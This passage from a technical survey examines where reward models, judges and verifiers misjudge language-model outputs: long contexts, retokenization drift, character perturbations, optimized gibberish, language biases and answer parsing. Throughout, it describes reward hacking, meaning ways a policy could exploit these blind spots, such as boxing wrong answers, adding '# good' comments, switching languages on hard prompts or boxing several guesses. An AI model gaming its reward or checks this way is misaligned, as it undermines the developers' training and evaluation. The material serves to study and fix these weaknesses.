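A reward model can make little use of its context even when the text isn't especially long. In *Lost in the Context*, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on Anthropic's dialogue data, then removed increasing amounts of each conversation, starting from the beginning. Accuracy fell only from 72.0% to 68.5% when 90% of the context was gone.

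Focusing on the end of a conversation is partly reasonable, because the end usually contains the request that the response has to answer. Dou and colleagues found that the relevant passages tend to be near the end, and they think this teaches the model to neglect the rest. In a few more worrying cases, they edited the context so that a good response no longer suited it, and the rewards stayed high.

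Their method, AttnRM, uses a language model to mark the relevant parts of the context and adds two terms to the usual loss:

loss = preference loss − β · Z + γ · J

Z is the average attention the reward model gives to the marked parts, and J measures how unevenly it spreads that attention. Without J, the model could satisfy the new objective by attending heavily to a few arbitrary tokens. On preference data from other sources, average accuracy rose from 58.8% to 60.7%.

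The policies improved more than that small gain suggests. After PPO, the policy trained with AttnRM beat one trained with a standard reward model in 62% of summarization comparisons and lost in 29%. On helpful dialogue, it won 38% and lost 22%, with many ties. The benefit was largest on summarization, which makes sense because a summary can't be judged without its source.

### Newer judges on long inputs

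The judges Tang and colleagues tested are now old. Subramanian tested newer ones on 243 long-context pairs from LongRewardBench. GPT-5.6 got 81% right without reasoning and 83% with it, Claude Haiku 5.5 got 73%, and Claude Opus 5.5 got 72%. The best decision models reached 71%.

Accuracy dropped between 4K and 32K, from 78% to 61% for Jev and from 78% to 56% for Kev-4B, a small open decision model. The 64K results come from only nine items. Some very low scores again have a trivial cause. For example, the decision model d1-ultra got 0% at 64K because its window is 32,000 tokens and Subramanian counted rejected inputs as wrong.

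Broken formats can't account for all of the decline. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested Jev on questions about long texts, where it only has to choose among given options. Its accuracy was 93.5% on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, but 74.5% at around 20,000. Jev and two recent generative models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, all used evidence in the middle of the text least. A judge needs the same reading skills, although these tests did not involve judging responses.

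Finding the right passage is not the only difficulty. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) put irrelevant essay text between the evidence and the question in tests of two older models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The models could retrieve all the evidence and still fail problems they solved when the input was short.

### Whether a policy can exploit weak judging of long texts

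A policy rewarded for length moves towards the range where many judges are weakest, and its mistakes there may be penalised less. This is an inference from two separate sets of results. Long-RewardBench mostly varies the length of the context, which the user normally supplies, whereas length bias concerns the response. In Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT runs, responses grew from 100 to 230 tokens, far below the lengths at which the judges fail. The effect is more plausible for reasoning models and agents, which can generate tens of thousands of tokens themselves.

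Tang and colleagues tested whether a judge's weakness on long inputs affects the model that learns from it. They sampled two answers to each of 4,000 long prompts, had a judge pick the better one and fine-tuned the model on the picks. Llama 3.1 8B scored 35.0 on a long-text benchmark before training, 34.6 after training on the original judge's picks and 35.9 after training on the retrained judge's picks. With Qwen3-8B the order was the same but the differences were smaller. Training on the weak judge's picks thus didn't help and may have done slight harm. But a single round of picking between two answers gives a model little chance to find and amplify a judge's errors.

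Dou and colleagues ran full reinforcement learning, but they compared the final policies by win rate and did not measure whether the policies had learned to ignore the context. A direct test would train a policy that can vary the length of its responses, then use a reliable scorer to check whether its errors become more frequent in the long responses that the judge evaluates inaccurately.

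## Tokenization and character-level changes

Even when a response isn't truncated, the scorer or trainer may receive something different from what the policy wrote, because software converts the policy's tokens to text and back, sometimes several times. Small differences in spelling or layout that a person would hardly notice can also change a reward model's score.

### One text, several token sequences

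A tokenizer always splits a given text in the same way. A policy can write the same text with other tokens, because its vocabulary contains parts of words as well as whole words. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind*, a blog post about the training library Miles, uses "Hello" as an example:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| The policy samples two tokens | 3 ("Hel") and 7 ("lo") |
| Software decodes them | "Hello" |
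| The tokenizer encodes the text again | 4 ("Hello") |

If the pipeline stored only the text, the trainer would update the policy as if it had sampled token 4. Suppose the policy gave "Hello" a probability of 0.60 and "Hel" a probability of 0.01, and the response had a positive advantage. An update on the sampled tokens would make "Hel" more likely at this position and "Hello" less likely, while an update on token 4 would do the opposite.

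This problem got its name from *No More Retokenization Drift*, a post by the Agent Lightning team on the blog of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. Agent Lightning is Microsoft's software for training agents. In the post's example, a policy writes "HAVING" as the tokens "H" and "AVING", and the tokenizer later splits it into "HAV" and "ING".

The scorer receives the same word in both cases, so the reward is the same. This kind of drift therefore corrupts the training update but doesn't create a blind spot.

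This drift is also rare. Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, sampled 2,048 responses from each of four models in three settings, then decoded and re-encoded them. With the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, 4% to 5% of responses to school maths problems had different tokens afterwards. In every other setting, at most 0.4% did. The affected responses differed in only 2.6 tokens on average, so drift never affected more than 0.08% of all tokens.

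### When the text changes too

Drift mostly affects agents. A program that trains on single responses can easily keep the sampled tokens, but an agent usually runs inside a *harness*, software that operates its tools and exchanges text messages with the model. After each tool call, the harness adds the result to the conversation, and a chat template turns the conversation into a new prompt. This can change the text as well as the tokens:

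- Spacing can change. LMSYS describes a tool call containing `{"cmd":"ls"}` that comes back as `{"cmd": "ls"}`, because the software parses the call and then writes it out again in its own style.
- Reasoning can disappear. The default templates of Qwen3 and Kimi K2 remove any reasoning that comes before the last user message. Some harnesses present terminal output as a user message, so every new output erases the reasoning before it.
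- Errors can disappear. According to the Agent Lightning team, the software that parses tool calls sometimes corrects invalid JSON, the format in which models usually write them.

Dong and Qin built a few test cases for these steps. A second pass through the chat template left the text unchanged in only two of six cases, and rewriting a tool call changed the text in all nine attempts.

An extra space is unlikely to matter to a scorer. The other two changes can create a blind spot if they happen before scoring. When the template removes reasoning, the scorer doesn't see it. When a parser repairs broken JSON, a broken call and a valid one lead to the same result, so the reward can't favour the valid one. The Agent Lightning team warns that this stops training from removing such errors. The errors do no harm if the finished agent always runs behind the same parser, but they may cause failures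 behind a stricter one.

Decoding a response into text and re-encoding it occasionally changes its content. Among their 24,576 responses, Dong and Qin found three that the generation limit had cut off in the middle of a character, and decoding replaced the partial character with a placeholder. In three others, the model had spelled out the name of a special token in ordinary characters, and re-encoding turned the name into the real special token. A reward model's tokenizer could make the same conversion, and the reward model would then receive part of the response as formatting.

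### How much drift affects training

To measure the effect on the update, Dong and Qin trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on three-digit addition. They computed one update from a batch of eight responses, and another from the same batch after splitting some of its tokens in two without changing the text. The distance between two updates ΔW and ΔW′ is

c = ‖ΔW − ΔW′‖ / (½‖ΔW‖ + ½‖ΔW′‖)

Dividing this by the distance between updates on two different batches gives a ratio R. If R is 1, changing the tokens moves the update as far as replacing all the responses does.

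Splitting one randomly chosen token per response, or about one token in 25, gave an R of 0.56. The effect was larger when the split came early in the response (0.72) than late (0.43). With a third of the tokens split, R was 0.95. The direction of these errors was also partly the same from batch to batch, so they may add up over a training run instead of averaging out.

But the smallest share of tokens they split was 3%, almost 40 times the highest share they found in their re-encoding test. Re-encoding also tends to join tokens, as with "Hello", rather than split them.

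The effect on final accuracy is uncertain even at a high rate of splitting. Dong and Qin trained 18 pairs of models on fixed sets of responses, with a tenth of the tokens split for one model in each pair. The model trained on the original tokens ended up more accurate in 14 pairs. On average, it was ahead by 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8. In their planned analysis, they dropped two pairs and found a clearer difference of 2.9 points, but they give it less weight because the rule for dropping pairs favoured that result.

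Reweighting the update is not a general remedy. A standard correction compares the probabilities that two versions of a model give to the same token, but after drift the two sides no longer have the same tokens. Dong and Qin prove a stronger result for a simple model that stores its probabilities in tables. Suppose the policy can write "aa", "ab", "ba" or "bb", and training reinforces "ab". If each string is one token, the update changes the ratio between "ba" and "bb" by

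Δ log(π(ba) / π(bb)) = λ(π(bb) − π(ba))

where λ is the weight of the update. If each letter is a token, the update changes only the choice of the first letter and the choice after "a". The ratio between "ba" and "bb" stays the same whatever the weight. Unless those two strings are equally likely, the two updates can agree only if both are zero. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, in which all the probabilities share parameters.

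Small mismatches have more chances to accumulate in long agent runs. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model that makes over 300 tool calls on some tasks. They eliminated token drift in the training text. They also fixed a separate mismatch, where different parts of the network could process the same token during generation and training. Together, the two changes reduced the gap between generation and training log-probabilities from 0.021 to 0.013. They report only the combined effect, so drift's share of the gap is unknown.

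### Passing token numbers through unchanged

The fix is to keep the sampled token IDs and train on those. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) summarizes this as "never re-encode tokens you've decoded". vLLM added an option that returns the token IDs along with the text.

The training program keeps a list of tokens and appends whatever the policy samples. It decodes a copy to check whether the policy has called a tool, but never puts the decoded text back into the prompt. Only the tool's result needs encoding. To get its tokens, the program renders a dummy conversation with and without a tool result and takes the difference.

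This works only if adding a tool result leaves the earlier tokens unchanged. Hugging Face found that 18 of 19 model families met this condition. The exception was Qwen3, whose template adds an empty reasoning block to the last assistant message and removes it once another message follows, but a one-line change fixes this.

Miles also checks its token list against a fresh rendering of the conversation after each run. The markers between messages must match exactly, but it compares what lies between them as text rather than tokens, so harmless differences in tokenization aren't flagged. Two other agent-training systems, *ProRL Agent* (2026) and *Polar* (2026), also preserve the sampled tokens, and *Polar* marks only those as trainable.

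The original tokens must be in place before the policy writes its next message. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agent Lightning v1.0* that some frameworks put them back when assembling the training data. If the policy wrote its next message from re-encoded tokens, this trains that message on a prompt the policy never received. He and colleagues instead join consecutive calls only if their tokens match, and otherwise start a new training sample.

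Some agents also replace old messages with a summary when a conversation gets too long. Hugging Face advises treating everything up to the last such change as a fixed prompt and training only on what follows. For a long run, that may leave a few hundred trainable tokens out of tens of thousands.

Training on the policy's exact tokens corrects the update but not the reward. If a parser repairs a broken tool call and the task then succeeds, the update reinforces the broken call. To discourage these errors, the developer has to check the policy's original text before the parser changes it.

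### reWordBench: small changes and large drops

Even without a conversion error, a reward model may score a text differently after a trivial change. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the response pairs in RewardBench in 28 ways that shouldn't affect which response is better. Some changes follow a fixed template, such as adding quotation marks. Others imitate everyday noise, such as typing errors, and still others target code, mathematics or safety questions.

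Wu and colleagues tested seven reward models that output a score and three that work as judges, all from the top of RewardBench's rankings in December 2024. They measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model prefers the better response. These are the results for five of the ten models, in percent before and after each change:

| Change | Skywork Llama 8B | QRM Llama 8B | InternLM2 20B | Skywork Gemma 27B | Skywork Critic 70B (judge) |
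|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92 → 91 | 71 → 69 | 89 → 89 | 85 → 82 | 93 → 92 |
| Typos from neighbouring keys | 91 → 87 | 75 → 81 | 88 → 82 | 83 → 66 | 92 → 90 |
| Paraphrase | 91 → 75 | 75 → 65 | 88 → 80 | 83 → 68 | 92 → 82 |
| Look-alike characters | 90 → 59 | 75 → 55 | 88 → 53 | 83 → 63 | 92 → 59 |
| Answer formats swapped | 95 → 73 | 55 → 53 | 94 → 95 | 91 → 71 | 97 → 83 |

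Extra spaces barely affected any of the ten models. Look-alike characters, such as a Cyrillic "е" in place of a Latin "e", brought most models close to chance accuracy, although a person can't see the difference. Tokenization probably explains the contrast. A space before a comma leaves the words intact, while a foreign letter inside a word makes the tokenizer break it into unusual pieces.

Typos affected the models differently. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model lost 17 points, while QRM gained 6, perhaps because the typos hid a misleading cue. The paraphrase results are harder to interpret because a language model wrote the paraphrases and may have changed the quality of some responses. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee that the paraphrases kept the original meaning.

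The changes also affected the ranking of the reward models. Of the seven that output scores, the most accurate one on the original pairs no longer ranked first under 18 of the 28 changes.

### Which of these weaknesses a policy could use

Most of the changes apply equally to both responses. In those cases, a drop in accuracy shows that the reward model is less reliable on the changed text. It doesn't show that a policy would score higher by making the change, and a policy that wrote with Cyrillic letters might well score lower.

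In RewardBench's maths pairs, the better response always gives its final answer in a LaTeX box, and the worse one gives it under the heading "# Answer". Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats and left the solutions unchanged. The accuracy of Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model fell from above 95% to 73%. Across the models, scores tended to fall for correct solutions and rise for wrong ones.

A model that relied only on the format would have dropped to about 5%. This one still judged most pairs by their content, but the format decided the outcome in more than a fifth of them. A policy could therefore raise its reward by boxing its answers, even wrong ones. The gain is limited, because once every response has a box, the bonus no longer separates good responses from bad ones.

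Comments in code had a stronger effect. When Wu and colleagues added "# bad" to each line of the correct program and "# good" to each line of the faulty one, accuracy fell to between 10% and 63%, depending on the model. Most models' accuracy changed much less when every line of both programs had "# bad". A policy can easily write flattering comments, so this weakness looks more exploitable than the others, but Wu and colleagues didn't train a policy to test this.

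### Training a reward model to ignore wording

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. For a response y with a human rating s and a paraphrase ỹ, the loss is

(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

The first term fits the rating, and the second penalizes any difference between the two scores. With α set to 10, accuracy across the 28 changes was as follows, in percent:

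| RewardBench category | Standard training | Drop | Regularized training | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 15.3 | 90.5 → 82.6 | 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 54.1 | 16.6 | 66.4 → 57.7 | 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 9.2 | 78.9 → 73.1 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 | 20.7 | 84.9 → 69.1 | 15.8 |

On Chat Hard, which contains conversations with subtle differences, the drop shrank from 16.6 to 8.7 points. About half of that reduction comes from lower accuracy on the original pairs, and the rest comes from a 3.6-point gain on the altered ones. On safety questions, the regularized model was worse both before and after the changes.

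The training used paraphrases, yet on Chat Hard it reduced the drop from paraphrasing only from 6.6 to 6.4 points, while the drop from all other changes fell from 17.1 to 8.9. The extra term may have made the model less sensitive to surface detail in general.

Wu and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of 64 responses, and in one setup they fine-tuned a model on the picks. A judge preferred the regularized reward model's results to the standard one's in up to 59% of comparisons. Wu and colleagues didn't run reinforcement learning, which gives a policy far more opportunity to find the remaining weaknesses.

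*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) later tested 26 reward models and found a similar pattern. It measured how much a change reduced a model's confidence in the better response, even if the model's choice stayed the same. On chat questions, confidence fell significantly for 3 models when the prompt had extra spaces, for 11 when it had typos, and for 20 when words in the responses were replaced with synonyms.

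Zang and colleagues also used each of ten of these reward models to train two policies with PPO, the first normally and the second with altered prompts and response styles. The more sensitive the reward model, the worse the second policy did against the first, with a rank correlation of −0.88. However, they had picked five models with low sensitivity and five with high, and leaving out the middle tends to make a correlation look stronger.

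### Gibberish that outscores good answers

These tests used changes chosen in advance, whereas *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to search for text that a reward model overrates. A language model wrote responses, and a fixed mapping turned them into gibberish by replacing their tokens with others. The search trained the language model to raise the reward model's score for the gibberish. The paper tried two mappings against two reward models. One of these reward models, the Llama-based one below, ranked first on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark.

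| Text | Average score, Llama-based model | Average score, Qwen-based model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers by GPT-5 | +17.48 | +8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| Optimized gibberish, first mapping | +33.64 | +16.86 |
| Optimized gibberish, second mapping | +43.78 | +14.81 |

With the second mapping, the Llama-based model scored all 800 test responses higher than GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. Random tokens scored low, which shows that the model doesn't give high scores to nonsense in general and that the search had to find particular patterns.

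Zhang and colleagues cut the responses from the first mapping to different lengths and scored what remained. The first 1,792 of the 2,048 tokens averaged about +7, well below GPT-5's average, while the full responses averaged above +30. The researchers conclude that the effect depends on length, but the cut also removed the ending, and their test can't separate the effect of length from that of the ending. In either case, scoring only the first 1,792 tokens would not have revealed the problem.

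### Could ordinary training find such text?

These results show that a reward model can rank high on a benchmark and still give its highest scores to nonsense. They are much weaker evidence that an ordinary policy would end up writing such nonsense.

A policy can exploit a reward model's errors on gibberish only if it sometimes writes gibberish, and an ordinary policy almost never writes long stretches of it. The mapping removed this obstacle by turning even fluent writing into gibberish. Moving toward gibberish would also lower an ordinary policy's reward at first. With the second mapping, the gibberish averaged −18.15 before optimization. A policy that writes sensible answers would probably score well above that, so its first attempts at gibberish would get negative advantages, and training would make them rarer. Zhang and colleagues' search started at these low scores, so it didn't have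 to give up a higher reward first.

The search also had no penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose a penalty subtracts β · log(π/π_ref) for each token, where π and π_ref are the token's probabilities under the trained policy and the frozen starting model. Suppose the trained policy gives every token of its gibberish a probability of 1, while the frozen model gives 200 of them a probability of e⁻¹⁰, about 1 in 22,000. Even if the remaining tokens are repetitive enough to add no penalty, the total is 2,000β. Gibberish that scores 26.3 points more than a good answer, as with the second mapping, would then outscore the good answer after the penalty only if β were below about 0.013.

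A weak penalty might therefore not be enough if a policy ever reached this region, and some recipes have no penalty. Still, in ordinary training a policy is much more likely to find faults close to normal writing, such as a favoured answer format or the lone punctuation marks that some judges accept.

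## Languages the scorer reads poorly

A scorer can also misjudge a response because of the language it is written in. The scorer may fail to tell good answers from bad ones in that language, score everything in it too high or too low, or reject correct answers that follow local conventions. These errors affect training differently, and only some reward a policy for switching languages.

### Why a scorer can be weaker than its policy

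A policy and its reward model often start from similar pretrained models, which were trained on text in many languages. But the reward model's preference data are mostly in English. *MR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025) lists 17 earlier reward models and judges, 13 of which cover a single language. A reward model can therefore end up scoring a policy's fluent Hindi without ever having been trained on a comparison between two Hindi answers.

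Tokenizers add to the problem because they split languages that are rare in their training data into more pieces. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) measured the improbability that language models assigned to the same responses in 23 languages. The average per token was nearly the same everywhere, but the total varied by a factor of 2.6, so the number of tokens must vary by roughly that much too. At that ratio, an answer that takes 1,000 tokens in one language takes 2,600 in another, and a 2,048-token limit would remove about a fifth of the longer version. TRL's default of dropping preference pairs over 1,024 tokens would also discard more training data in the languages that already have the least.

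### Ranking answers outside English

Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *M-REWARDBENCH*, made the first broad measurement of reward models across languages. They translated RewardBench into 23 languages with Google Translate and filtered out bad translations. The benchmark covers chat, hard chat, safety, reasoning and translation, the last only for Chinese and German.

On average, standard reward models scored over 8 points lower in other languages than in English, and the worst lost more than 13. Judges lost 3 points on average and 6 at most. Some models' accuracy also varied widely between languages. URM, a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, ranked 79.8% of pairs correctly in Spanish but 64.0% in Hebrew, while GPT-4 Turbo stayed between 82% and 85% in every language. The ten best models lost only about 2 points on reasoning, perhaps because equations and code hardly change in translation.

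Part of the loss comes from the translations. Scores were 1 to 3 points lower with a weaker translation program. Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish agreed with the benchmark's preferred answers 80% to 87% of the time at first, and 94% to 98% of the time after corrections.

Newer judges have a much smaller gap, as Anugraha and colleagues' results show (accuracy in percent):

| Judge | English | 23 other languages | Gap |
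|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 7B v2.0 | 72.1 | 67.3 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, not trained as a judge | 89.7 | 88.5 | 1.3 |
| R3, Qwen3-14B trained on English judgments | 91.0 | 88.1 | 2.9 |
| mR3, Qwen3-14B trained on 72 languages | 90.8 | 89.2 | 1.6 |
| Nemotron Multilingual 49B | 89.6 | 89.0 | 0.6 |

In the three Qwen3 rows, training on English judgments raised the English score and slightly lowered the others, which shows how English data can create the gap. Standard reward models have improved too. *CroCo* (2026) reports that Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B beats the original M-RewardBench baselines.

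We can learn little about rarer languages from these results. *Lost in Translation* (2026), which builds a similar benchmark for judges of images and text, points out that none of M-RewardBench's languages is low-resource (short of training data), and adds Bengali and Kazakh. A review, *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), describes an evaluation in which a judge agreed very little with people on Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi. Its average agreement was 0.49 when it compared two answers and 0.31 when it scored them one at a time, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

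### Safe and unsafe answers

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, measured how strongly a model prefers a safe answer y_s to an unsafe one y_u in different languages. Their *reward gap* is

RG = (1/|y_s|) log π(y_s | x) − (1/|y_u|) log π(y_u | x)

where |y| is the number of tokens. It compares the average log-probability per token that the model itself gives to each answer, and no separate scorer is involved. Some preference-training methods use this quantity as the reward.

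Zhao and colleagues translated 100 safety questions and answer pairs. The table also gives the attack success rate, roughly the percentage of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse.

| Model and measure | English | Chinese | Korean | Arabic | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward gap | 1.58 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, attack success | 9 | 22 | 50 | 15 | 55 | 57 |
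| Qwen2.5 7B, reward gap | 1.87 | 1.81 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, attack success | 13 | 9 | 21 | 20 | 69 | 98 |

Tokenization may account for some of the difference. If a language needs twice as many tokens for the same text and the total log-probabilities don't change, the per-token gap halves. But halving can't explain a fall from 1.58 to 0.04.

MPO trains the model to bring its gap in every other language closer to its English gap. For Llama, this lowered the average attack success rate on a multilingual set of harmful prompts from 32% to 6%. A model's safety preferences in English can therefore carry over to other languages, but the experiment didn't test how a separate reward model would score the same answers.

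### Scoring a whole language too high or too low

Zhou and colleagues had four reward models and four judges score the same content in English and the 22 other languages they took from M-RewardBench, using only the worse response from each pair. Both kinds of scorer tended to give higher scores in languages with less text on the web. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic got some of the highest scores, and English, French, Spanish and Italian some of the lowest. For the judges, the difference was about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. Two newer judges also had the bias, with a range of 0.55 to 0.63 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.71 to 1.28 for Qwen3-32B.

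Ranking accuracy doesn't reveal this. Suppose a score is the sum of a quality term q and an offset b that depends on the language ℓ:

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + b(ℓ)

Both responses in a benchmark pair are in the same language, so b(ℓ) cancels when their scores are compared. It matters when a developer applies one cut-off to all languages. With a cut-off at the median score, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model accepted 23% of the bad responses to safety prompts in English and 67% in Ukrainian, although it ranked 93% of the English pairs and 87% of the Ukrainian pairs correctly.

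Zhou and colleagues suggest that scorers are more lenient when they are less certain. Languages whose responses had a lower total probability got higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But the average per token hardly varied, so the total depends almost entirely on the number of tokens, and the correlation could also reflect a preference for length. Neither explanation is complete, because within a single language the less probable chat responses tended to score lower.

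Translation may also have contributed. Zhou and colleagues describe the benchmark as translated by professionals, but Gureja and colleagues say they used Google Translate and had people check the results. The scorers read the original text only in English, and a translation program may tidy up a badly written answer.

### Which errors pay a policy to switch

An offset has no effect on GRPO when all the responses to a prompt are in one language, because subtracting the group average removes it. If one response is in a different language, the offset can determine the update. For example, if four answers are equally good but one is in a language with a positive offset b, the rewards are b, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the answer in that language gets an advantage of 1.5 however small b is.

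It is less clear whether a real scorer would reward switching languages. Zhou and colleagues paired each response with a prompt in the same language, so they didn't measure how a Hindi answer to an English question scores. They found that Aya Expanse 32B, used as a judge, scored Hindi content higher than the same content in English. Yet in *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), the same model almost always chose an English answer over one in the language of the question, while other judges almost always chose the answer in the question's language. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) proposes a direct test, in which a judge compares an answer with a translation of that answer and should usually call a tie.

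If a scorer is worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones in some language, a policy gains reward by switching to that language only on prompts it usually gets wrong. Suppose the scorer accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones in English, but 60% and 40% in another language. If the policy is correct with probability p in either language, its expected reward is 0.1 + 0.8p in English and 0.4 + 0.2p in the other. Switching increases expected reward when p is below one half.

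When a scorer rejects correct answers because of their language or notation, it pushes the policy away from that language or notation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that a checker marked five of six correct answers wrong because they wrote thousands the Greek way. A policy can respond by switching languages, as Qwen did when Egashira and colleagues' verifier rejected English. Some judges also wrongly accept one-word answers in Chinese, Japanese or Spanish, but they accept bare punctuation too, so that fault isn't specific to a language.

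Zhou and colleagues reduced the differences in acceptance rates between languages by 61% on average by subtracting an estimated offset for each language. The correction depends on a language detector, which can mislabel text that mixes languages. When they wrapped Hindi content in English, the detector labelled 44% of the prompts as English, and the share above the cut-off rose from 50% to 75%.

### Policies that changed language in training

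The clearest case of a policy switching language for reward comes from machine translation. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained small models to translate from English, with separate rewards for accuracy and readability. A Llama model meant to write easy Japanese began to answer in simple English. The Japanese readability formula gave one such answer 0.99, apparently because English contains no difficult Japanese words.

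After training with ordinary GRPO on translation into Chinese, the share of outputs in other languages rose from 14.7% to 68.7%, and GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's in only 33% of comparisons. Ordinary GRPO adds the rewards before normalizing them, so the reward that varies more, here readability, has more influence. When Ichihara and colleagues normalized each reward separately, the share of outputs in other languages fell to 5.6%. With ordinary GRPO and a large penalty for output that wasn't Chinese, it fell to 1.2%, and the win rate against the original model rose to 71.5%.

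A policy can also switch languages because the scorer doesn't check which one it uses. Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, used GRPO to train a 30-billion-parameter model for English and eight Indian languages on maths, multiple-choice questions, structured output and office tasks. The reward did not depend on language. On a separate test with questions about passages in Indian languages, the share of English answers rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. Average word overlap with the correct answers fell from 36.5 to 17.2 on this test but rose on its English version.

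A table in the same paper lists 80% of this model's answers as mostly in Indian scripts, which contradicts the 91.7% figure. According to the caption, nobody measured the 80% figure for this model. The drop in the test score doesn't depend on either figure.

During training, answers in Latin script scored 0.168 higher than Indian-script answers to the same prompt. Nearly all of the difference came from structured output and office tasks, where a correct answer can consist of English field and function names. The difference in maths was almost zero. Because the answers also differed in content and length, and the overall difference drops to 0.066 when short answers are included, Raj and colleagues treat the result as an association between script and score. It doesn't show that the graders were worse at reading Indian languages.

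No published study appears to show a policy switching to a language because a preference-trained reward model or judge was bad at scoring text in that language. Zhou and colleagues suggest this could happen but did not train a policy. The closest case is the readability formula in the translation experiment, but that formula was not designed to score English.

### Mixed languages in the reasoning

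Reasoning models often mix languages. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that they do this mostly in their reasoning, that their final answers tend to stay in the user's language, and that they mix more on harder problems. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) points out that a reward for the final answer puts no direct pressure on the wording of the reasoning.

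Rewards can also cause language mixing, separately from drift. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through training and tested it on English maths problems. Mixing rose from 25% to 100%. Mixed responses received higher rewards than single-language responses to the same problem, so GRPO reinforced them. These higher rewards were accurate, because the mixed responses were more often correct. According to Raj and colleagues, the same study found that forcing the model to use one language lowered its MATH-500 score by 5.6 points.

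### Language-consistency rewards and their cost

Developers who want readable reasoning can add a reward for staying in one language. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares training with and without this reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. Language consistency declined steadily without the reward but held when it was added, with about the same maths results and slightly worse coding results. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* cites an experiment in which consistency fell to zero when only accuracy was rewarded, and adding a consistency term restored it without reducing accuracy.

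For their second model, Raj and colleagues added training on instructions in Indian languages and a reward of up to 0.3 for the share of answer words in the right script. Exact matches on the Indian-language passage test rose from the first model's 12.9% to 32.0%, but scores fell by 13.9 points on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, and by 13.1 on LiveCodeBench. They changed several other settings too, so the language reward may not be responsible for the losses. The reward also didn't reliably control the script, since the share of output in the right script fell from 95.1% to 84.6% on one instruction test. In an earlier attempt with only Indian-language data, the model answered English prompts in Indian scripts.

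A reward for language consistency also needs a scorer, which can have blind spots. *Think Natively* (2025) uses a language detector and gives 0 if the reasoning and answer are entirely in the user's language, and −1 otherwise. A second reward comes from a stronger model that compares the reasoning with an English version. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) found that models trained this way often wrote poor reasoning full of Chinese and English words, with just enough of the required language to pass the detector. Scoring the share of words in the right language would make this harder, but a policy could still pad the text with easy words in that language.

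## Answers and tool calls that a program cannot parse

Like every rule-based verifier, the checker that rejected Greek number formatting accepts only the forms of answer that its programmers planned for. Its errors are mostly false negatives. Sometimes the software can't parse an output at all, and the developer has to decide what reward to give it.

### From a response to a 0 or a 1

A verifier finds the final answer by searching the response for patterns. Hugging Face's Math-Verify, a widely used open-source verifier, tries specific patterns before general ones. If a pattern matches several times, it starts with the last match, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms. If NVIDIA's verifier finds no match, it records the answer as "[INVALID]", which then fails the comparison like any wrong answer.

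A verifier can misgrade a response that contains two boxed answers. Suppose the correct answer is 1/2, and the response boxes 3/4, then corrects this to a boxed 1/2. A verifier that reads the last box accepts the response, while one that reads the first box, like the teaching example in TRL's documentation, rejects it. If the response instead boxes 1/2 first and wrongly changes it to 3/4, the first-box verifier accepts a wrong final answer. Neither rule works for an equation with the solutions 3 and −2 if the response boxes them separately, because each rule extracts only one solution. Accepting any matching box would fix that case, but a policy could then earn the reward by boxing several guesses separately.

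The verifier then normalizes the answer and compares it with the reference. If normalization only deletes spaces and units, "1/2" and "0.5" remain different, so a verifier that compares strings returns 0, while one that calculates both values returns 1. Computer algebra can also match √8 with 2√2.

Numerical comparison usually allows a small difference because decimals are often rounded, but this tolerance can let wrong answers through. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested a verifier that tolerates a relative error of 10⁻⁴. It rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one from 10,000 upward, where an error of one is within the tolerance. Overall, 16% of the off-by-one answers passed. This is a small, naturally occurring version of the near-miss error that Egashira and colleagues planted in their verifier.

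### How often verifiers reject correct answers

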